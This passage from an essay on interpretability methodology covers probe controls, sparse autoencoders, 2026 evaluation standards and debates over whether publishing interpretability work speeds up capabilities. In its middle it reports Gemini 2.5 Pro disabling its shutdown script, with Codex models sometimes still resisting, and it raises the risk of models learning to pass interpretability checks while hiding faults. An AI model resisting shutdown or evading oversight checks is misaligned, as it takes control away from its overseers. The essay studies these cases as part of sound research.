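| Linear, which only weighs and adds the numbers | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Small neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes score about equally well on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units also gets nearly 93% of the nonsense tags right, so its score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to 10 units barely affects its accuracy on the real tags but makes it much worse at memorising the nonsense ones. The control also changes how ELMo's layers compare. Probes score slightly higher on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they are more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

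Other language researchers soon found problems with the control. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), they objected that it removes the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), researchers tested the assumption that the score on random tags depends only on the probe. If it did, replacing the trained model with a random one would have made no difference, but accuracy fell substantially. The score therefore also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the model's representations.

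The 2020 critics still agreed that probes need controls. But even a selective probe shows only that a model contains some information, not that the model uses it.

### Old methods on new forums

Many people in the newer interpretability community came from outside language research and did not know this history. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on forums such as LessWrong, in online chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication for safety reasons. Many language researchers did not know the newer community was growing, and the newcomers may have thought these researchers were uninterested because they were not on the forums.

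When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, language researchers complained on social media that much of the work was not new. Jacob Andreas wrote in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on controlling models through their representations, but said they had failed to engage with about five years of earlier research, including direct precedents and better baselines.

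Researchers can credit a technique to the wrong paper, as happened with activation patching. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and observe how the output changes. Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field attributed the technique to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020.

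Researchers who don't credit earlier work can adopt an old method without learning about its known faults, though the omission doesn't make their results false. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the old criticisms of probing also apply to sparse autoencoders and newer probes, including the lack of evidence that a model uses what they find. They belong to the older community, but they acknowledge that its main association had discouraged the newcomers with its former policy on preprints (papers shared before review).

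Peer review would have solved only part of the problem. Orgad, Barez and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that reviewers can accept a paper for a new method that hasn't been shown to be useful, and may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". In November 2026, seven years after Hewitt and Liang's paper, Barez and colleagues wrote that researchers still often report carefully selected examples and omit comparisons with obvious alternatives, such as random activations.

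Researchers also overstate what they have found. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims from interpretability papers by the kind of causal knowledge they imply, and finds that between 47% and 54% use stronger causal language than the evidence warrants. The range depends on how literally one reads conventional phrases. The count is also strict about hedging, since it treats "may encode" as "encodes".

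### What happened to sparse autoencoders

The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would make any activation in a model interpretable. Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders released that year, took more than a fifth as much computing power as training GPT-3. The team judged its progress by sparsity (how few features are active at once) and reconstruction (how well those features reproduce the original activation). Improving one usually makes the other worse, because an activation is easier to reproduce with more features.

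Researchers can measure reconstruction by putting the reproduced activations back into the model and checking how well it still predicts text. Barez and colleagues give the share of performance recovered as

(*L*<sub>reconstructed</sub> − *L*<sub>ablated</sub>) / (*L*<sub>original</sub> − *L*<sub>ablated</sub>)

Here *L* is the model's prediction error. For the ablated score, researchers replace the activations with zeros, averages or random noise. Suppose the error is 2.0 with the original activations, 2.4 with the reproduced ones and 10 with zeros. The autoencoder then recovers 95% of the model's performance. If the researchers use averages instead and the error rises only to 5, the same autoencoder recovers 87%. Neither figure shows whether the missing part matters for safety or any other purpose.

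Nanda and colleagues point out that the autoencoders' error contained more than noise, because larger autoencoders captured concepts that smaller ones had missed. The team felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders could do what it hoped.

Practical tasks were more informative. The team predicted that a probe built from autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, because people could interpret what it was using. The prediction was mostly wrong. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. As a counterexample, Nguyen and colleagues found that autoencoders seemed better for detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

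The team gave autoencoders lower priority but still considers them powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, two researchers it supervised, were using them to study why models make up facts when they came across features that seemed to track whether a model knew about a particular person or thing. By steering with these features, they could make a model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or say it didn't know the answer to a simple question. Many steering directions might interfere with the words "I don't know", but this result is more convincing because the search that found these features made no reference to refusing to answer.

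Tests by other researchers were also discouraging at first. In *AxBench* (2025), simple baselines steered language models better than sparse autoencoders did. Orgad and colleagues note that prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods in this benchmark. In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* challenged the verdict on autoencoders. Its researchers used a new way of labelling features and got autoencoders to steer about as well as LoRA, a standard method of adapting a model by training a small number of extra weights. They still don't regard autoencoders as a cure-all, and matching LoRA doesn't show that autoencoders can match prompting.

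The rebuttal suggests that poor labels caused much of the earlier failure. If the labels are wrong, a researcher who wants to steer towards a concept will pick the wrong feature, however good the autoencoder is. Practical tasks test everything the researchers did, including the labelling, so a useful method can look bad because of a mistake in another step.

A feature may not be stable even if the autoencoder that found it reconstructs well or the feature proves useful on one task. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a refusal feature that researchers had identified from chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that autoencoders can learn different features when training starts from different random values. Autoencoders have also had practical successes.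 Lee and colleagues cite a project in which boosting features for regular expressions, a notation for searching text, improved a model's performance on examples that needed them.

### An explanation without looking inside

Some tasks don't require examining a model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled its shutdown script, Nanda and colleagues wanted to know whether this apparent misalignment had a harmless explanation. Looking inside such a large model takes a lot of resources, so they read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused, and tried a clearer prompt, which ended the resistance.

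The prompt was a fair test, because Gemini could have continued to resist. But a model that wanted to keep running and gave way to firmer orders would have behaved the same way. The DeepMind team had no access to the internals of Codex models, so it could only speculate about why the clearer prompt sometimes failed in Palisade's tests of them. The team suggested that models specialised for coding may treat a shutdown script as another puzzle to solve.

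Nanda and colleagues used to think that looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. They now think either kind of evidence can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to disprove an explanation and combining evidence from several sources.

### Proposals from 2026

Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They illustrate the need for reproducibility with a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" must be masculine or feminine. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form might be detecting doctors, which would suggest bias, or detecting men. Both explanations fit the training data. Researchers can tell which is right only by testing sentences for which the explanations make different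 predictions, such as one about a male nurse.

Biderman and colleagues set a harder test, which is to predict what a model will do before anyone trains it. Charles Darwin made a similar prediction in 1862, when he examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay nearly 30 centimetres deep and concluded that a moth with a proboscis long enough to reach it must live there. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. AI companies can already forecast a model's overall prediction error from its size and computing budget, but researchers seldom forecast much else.

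Biderman and colleagues also complain that most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at a single point in its training, so researchers don't know whether the circuit would appear in a larger model or in one trained from different random values. Even if every experiment on one network supports a claim, it may describe an accident of that network's training. The evidence for curve detectors is broader, since Olah's team had seen them in four networks by 2020.

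Orgad and colleagues judge explanations by what people can do with them outside interpretability. They ask how precisely a paper describes an action that its findings make possible, and how well the researchers have shown that the action works. At a 2025 workshop devoted to this aim, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues also object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". A new steering method may beat every other steering method and still do worse than a well-written prompt.

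Their standard leaves some room for curiosity. They tell Bau that they don't disagree with his defence of it, and that not all work has to be useful immediately. They also have a broad idea of usefulness. One of their examples is a study that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing AI system, and showed that human grandmasters could learn them. Bau's laboratory would call this empowerment, and it has little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

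Barez and colleagues try to combine these demands in one framework. They ask whether a method identifies the parts of a model that affect a behaviour, how much of the behaviour those parts account for, and whether the finding holds up under changes such as a new random seed or a reworded prompt. They also ask whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour, and whether the explanation helps people predict or fix what the model does. They want researchers to choose baselines before applying their method, and to report failures as well as successes.

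The test of necessity uses much the same logic as Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Researchers disable a circuit and calculate the fraction of the model's performance that is lost. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the necessity score is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. They then compare this with the score for a random set of parts of the same size. If disabling the random set reduces accuracy to 30%, the set scores 0.63, and the circuit is only slightly more important than parts chosen by chance. If accuracy falls only to 76%, the random set scores 0.05, and the circuit is much more important.

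Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may be arbitrary and that the full evaluation could take too many resources for large studies. A method may also do well on one kind of task and badly on another. These are serious problems for small research groups, which may have to choose between testing one finding thoroughly and exploring several.

### Motive, training and incentives

Biderman and colleagues are unusual in linking standards directly to motive. They write that companies' needs and "anxieties about advanced AI" have pushed mainstream mechanistic interpretability towards explaining why a finished model gave a particular output. They would rather explain how training produced the behaviour. Their account may fit much of the field, but they don't compare the work of worried researchers with that of others. Murfet also studies training, but he does so out of worry that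 a model's good behaviour may be less deeply embedded than its abilities.

The DeepMind team's change of direction provides better evidence. Disappointing results seem to have changed its standards without any change of motive.

Strict tests have also come from people with different reasons for doing the research. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether a model represented grammar. The Alignment Research Center, which fears a catastrophe, doesn't consider even a tiny network understood without a good estimate of its accuracy. Olah has spoken of both beauty and safety, and his colleagues rebuilt a circuit by hand to check their explanation.

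Training and incentives explain more of the differences in standards than motive does. Language researchers had already seen probes find structure in random representations, so they had reason to demand controls. Newcomers who hadn't read that work had to rediscover the need for them. Conferences that reward new methods also give curious and worried researchers the same reason to put off the dull work of comparing their methods with prompting.

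People from language research and AI safety now write standards together. Michael Saxon, who complained in 2023 that some people studying language models ignored the language research literature, is now one of Lee's co-authors. Fazl Barez, who led the survey of interpretability for safety, helped write all four of the 2026 proposals, and Saphra helped write three. The proposals show that the two communities can agree on what counts as good evidence. But because the four proposals share authors, they aren't independent judgements that the field needs stricter tests.

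Motive probably matters more when researchers decide whether they have finished. Steering gave Anthropic a useful warning about Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the company understood how the steering worked. An auditor could reasonably have moved on to the next model, while a curious researcher would have wanted to know what the steering had done. The explanation of the Alignment Research Center's ten-weight network is complete, so a curious researcher can stop there, but an auditor still has nothing to use.

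## Whether curiosity-driven work speeds up dangerous capabilities

A researcher who keeps studying a model after an auditor would have stopped may learn something that helps other people build a stronger one. Some safety researchers think that any explanation of how a network works also shows how to improve its capabilities. Others worry more broadly that curiosity about intelligence produced today's AI, and that encouraging more curiosity could make matters worse.

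### Did curiosity create the danger?

When Ngo praised open-ended curiosity in the discussion of the DeepMind team's post, another commenter replied that curiosity seemed to have driven most AI progress until commercial incentives took over in recent years. The commenter is almost certainly Wei Dai, because the reply relies on the idea of "illegible" safety problems, which Dai set out in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai says curiosity has driven most of his own work too, that he may have been lucky in where it led, and that his early interest in cryptocurrency may have done more harm than good. He doubts that following an intuitive drive involves enough reasoning to find good strategies in a fast-changing world, and he would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to rely on it.

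Hinton's career fits this account. The journalist Robert Wright (2026) spoke to him for a 1984 article and afterward came across his name only occasionally. Four decades later, the approach Hinton had championed was working so well that he was warning the public about it.

Ngo replied that AI researchers spent the field's first few decades trying to understand cognition. In his view, they set that goal aside with the rise of deep learning, and especially of ever-larger models, to improve scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that anyone can fit such a story to the past, and suggested checking whether researchers were slow to take up deep learning because critics said it explained little about cognition. He suspected they were but hadn't checked.

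Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about alignment, tells a similar history in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He writes that people once tried and failed to develop a theory of how minds work, and that engineers now train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without trying to understand them. A reader objected that many of those early scientists had succeeded. Modern AI depends on the work of George Boole, who devised his algebra to explain the laws of thought, Alan Turing, who asked whether machines could think, and Hinton, who took up neural networks because he wanted to know how brains work.

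Both histories could be true: people who wanted to understand minds could have supplied the ideas, and people trying to raise scores could have made them powerful. A historian could support Dai's version by showing that those ideas would have come much later without curious researchers. Even then, we wouldn't know how much harm one more curious researcher does now, when companies are already spending heavily to make models stronger.

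Dai's other reason for caution applies even if nobody makes AI any stronger. A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it. They are unlikely to release an AI with a legible problem until someone solves it, but they would probably miss an illegible one. Suppose a model sometimes explains how to make poison, which everyone notices, and also reasons badly about unfamiliar moral questions, which nobody checks. A researcher who stops it from explaining poisons may cause it to be released sooner, while it still reasons badly about those moral questions.

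A curious researcher could easily speed up dangerous capabilities without noticing, but so could a worried one. The risk may be greater with proxy tasks, because researchers choose them from problems they can already see and measure. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai calls making hidden problems visible "of the highest importance". Lindsey's team did something close to this when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see what would happen, and found misbehaviour that the usual tests had missed.

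### Olah's bet on deliberate design

Soares expects that a language model's exact computations would turn out to be an "incredible mess" of hacks and coincidences. Untangling them could help developers direct the model towards the goals they intend, but it would also remove errors and wasted effort, so the model would reach correct conclusions faster and more often. Soares guesses that the gains in ability would come first, because it is easier to spot a model doing something stupid than to work out how to redirect its aims. Alignment researchers would then always stay behind, since someone nearby could use each new insight to build a stronger system.

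According to Hubinger's account in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah also thinks interpretability probably speeds up progress in AI, but he is willing to bet that the benefits are greater. His main uncertainty is whether people who understand their models can design better ones than automated methods can, such as neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many possible network layouts.

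If deliberate design wins out over automated search, interpretability speeds up AI, but it also leads developers to build systems whose workings they understand, which Olah expects to help alignment a great deal. If automated search wins out, interpretability has neither effect, but people can still use it to audit models.

Olah expects the benefit to be larger than the cost, but this reasoning doesn't show that it is. The reasoning also leaves out the possibility that developers borrow a few insights from interpretability and otherwise continue by trial and error. They would then have stronger models that they understood no better than before. A commenter in a later debate made this point about components, writing that someone could build AGI out of well-understood parts and still not understand the AGI.

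### From induction heads to hungry hippos

The best-known example of such borrowing is H3, a language model design from December 2022 whose full name is Hungry Hungry Hippos. Most language models use attention, which compares each word with the others, so the computation grows with *n*<sup>2</sup>, where *n* is the length of the text. H3 uses a state space model instead, which carries a running summary forward as it reads, and its computation grows with *n* log *n*. For 1,024 words, *n*<sup>2</sup> is about 1 million and *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* is about 10,000. Doubling the length makes attention four times as expensive but H3 only about 2.2 times. (Real costs also depend on constant factors that these formulas leave out.)

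The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* points out that H3's designers wrote that Anthropic's paper on induction heads had inspired them. The designers of Hyena, which builds on H3, wrote the same. The connection makes sense because induction heads continue repeated patterns, a specific ability that anyone trying to replace attention can try to reproduce.

H3 alarmed some safety researchers on Twitter and was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, which sets out the arguments and collects other researchers' opinions. In a later comment on H3, a commenter who is evidently Chan said he knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had contributed to the strongest models. He thought nearly all attempts to build extra structure into networks stop helping as the networks grow. He also warned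 against taking much comfort from this. So few advances of any kind last that each case is weak evidence, and a single lasting one could have a very large effect. He was judging the models of 2023, and an idea can still reach large models later through designs that build on it.

Potts answers sceptics who say interpretability never improves anything by listing the field's successes, including H3 and BASED, another design that drew on induction heads. His oldest example is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace what an image classifier was responding to and used it to find a classifier that beat the existing ones. Lee and colleagues' example of boosting a model's features for regular expressions belongs on the same list.

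Potts's most consequential example may be positional encodings, which give a model the position of each word in a text. Researchers studied the limitations of the original encodings and developed better ones, which helped make it possible for current models to take in very long documents. A commenter on H3 also named improved positional encodings as one of the few additions that have lasted. However, Potts describes this research as interpretability "in a broad sense". Under a broad enough definition, interpretability gets credit for major improvements in AI, but many of them have little to do with the circuits and features that people debated keeping secret in 2023.

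Potts wants more of these improvements, partly to recruit colleagues, and suggests that the field "diversify away from AI safety". Soares would see the achievements Potts lists as drawbacks.

Researchers can also use interpretability during training. Hubinger describes Olah's idea of giving a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself, much as teachers ask students to show their working. Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that combining interpretability with training on human feedback could easily improve both capabilities and alignment, and that people should find out how well it works. Both men saw that it could backfire if the model learned to pass the tools' checks while its faults became harder to detect.

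### Does exploring help the wrong people?

One commenter on the H3 post blamed exploratory research. Anthropic had studied language models in general, and its work inspired H3 and Hyena. A group called Team Shard had studied only what models value, and its work led to a steering method that might help alignment. The commenter argued that improving capabilities is easier than alignment, so people who explore without a target will mostly find things that help capabilities. The commenter concluded that researchers should study models' values, or something else that is mainly useful for safety.

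This is the most direct argument that working from curiosity is more dangerous than working towards a goal, but it compares only two projects. Another example from the same discussion suggests the opposite. Research on Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, inspired a steering method much like Team Shard's, although the game has no obvious connection with safety.

Another commenter questioned the reasoning, arguing that one more way to improve capabilities may make little difference if there are already many easy ones, while a single workable approach to alignment could be extremely valuable because people have so few. The commenter added that targeted research is good at solving the problems it targets but may never uncover one nobody knew existed.

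### Whether to publish

Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that no general rule would work. They recommended that researchers publish most results widely, but first show any with high potential for improving capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations. They thought that research into the workings of particular networks had so far led to very few gains in capabilities. But they expected the danger to grow with the usefulness of the research, so the lack of harm so far might only show that interpretability wasn't yet very useful. They also expected a few decisions to account for most of the effect, so publishing several minor findings safely doesn't show that a major one will be safe.

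Much of the disagreement is about how a finding's benefits spread. Suppose 100 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities. If publishing a result is like adding ten people to each group, safety research speeds up by 10% and capabilities research by only 0.1%. One commenter had this kind of comparison in mind when arguing that publishing is very good for relative progress. But if the result makes every researcher 1% more productive, both groups speed up by 1%, and safety research doesn't gain on capabilities research.

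The researchers who gave opinions for the post disagreed, although most of them were worried about AI risk:

| Researcher | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Publish and build a large field. Choosing good projects matters more than deciding what to publish, and newcomers worry far too much |
| Stephen Casper | If work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it. Those who do it should not stand to profit |
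| Lucius, who gave only a first name | Set up confidentiality agreements early, because understanding models well enough to align them would probably also make them much stronger |
| Nate Soares | Ideally, share freely inside a large community that keeps its results from outsiders and doesn't use them to advance capabilities |

Secrecy also has a drawback. One writer quoted in the comments compared interpretability tools to cars and guns, which improved through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. The writer preferred a future in which capabilities were six months further ahead but everyone could easily look inside their models. That preference depends on people using the tools to make models safer, and on six months not being decisive.

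### Are curious researchers less careful?

Someone who studies networks only to understand them has less reason to withhold a result that could speed up AI, and publishing it brings credit and interested colleagues. An academic at the University of Melbourne predicted something like this in the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post. The academic expected that colleagues they persuaded to take up interpretability would be drawn by its intrinsic interest or the prospect of status. These recruits would drift towards work that served both safety and capabilities, and would weaken the safety community's influence over what people publish. The academic still favoured recruiting them, since they would otherwise keep publishing ordinary capabilities research.

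This forecast comes from someone who knows the people involved and may well be right, but it isn't a record of what they did. It also mixes curiosity with the wish for status, and a wish for status alone could encourage people to publish.

The induction heads paper doesn't fit well with the idea that worried researchers are more careful. It came from Anthropic, where Olah's group described safety as its goal, yet it inspired people to build more efficient models. One commenter, apparently Nanda, thought the obvious benefit of publishing such great work was that many researchers could get "nerdsniped" into useful interpretability. Another commenter, who also admired the work, replied that "nerdsniping goes both ways" and gave Hyena as an example. A fascinating result also attracts people who want to build stronger models, whatever its discoverers intended.

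Employers may also affect what people study and share. Two commenters, neither with inside evidence, had different views of Anthropic's interpretability team. One guessed that the team faced substantial pressure to do work that helped the company with capabilities, while the other thought it probably chose its research directions almost entirely by itself.

The standards researchers proposed in 2026, such as reproducible claims and open reporting of failures, make withholding research harder to justify. A small trusted group can do some of the checking in private, but Soares's closed community would shut out many of the people most likely to notice a mistake, including the language researchers who had already learned how easily a probe can mislead.
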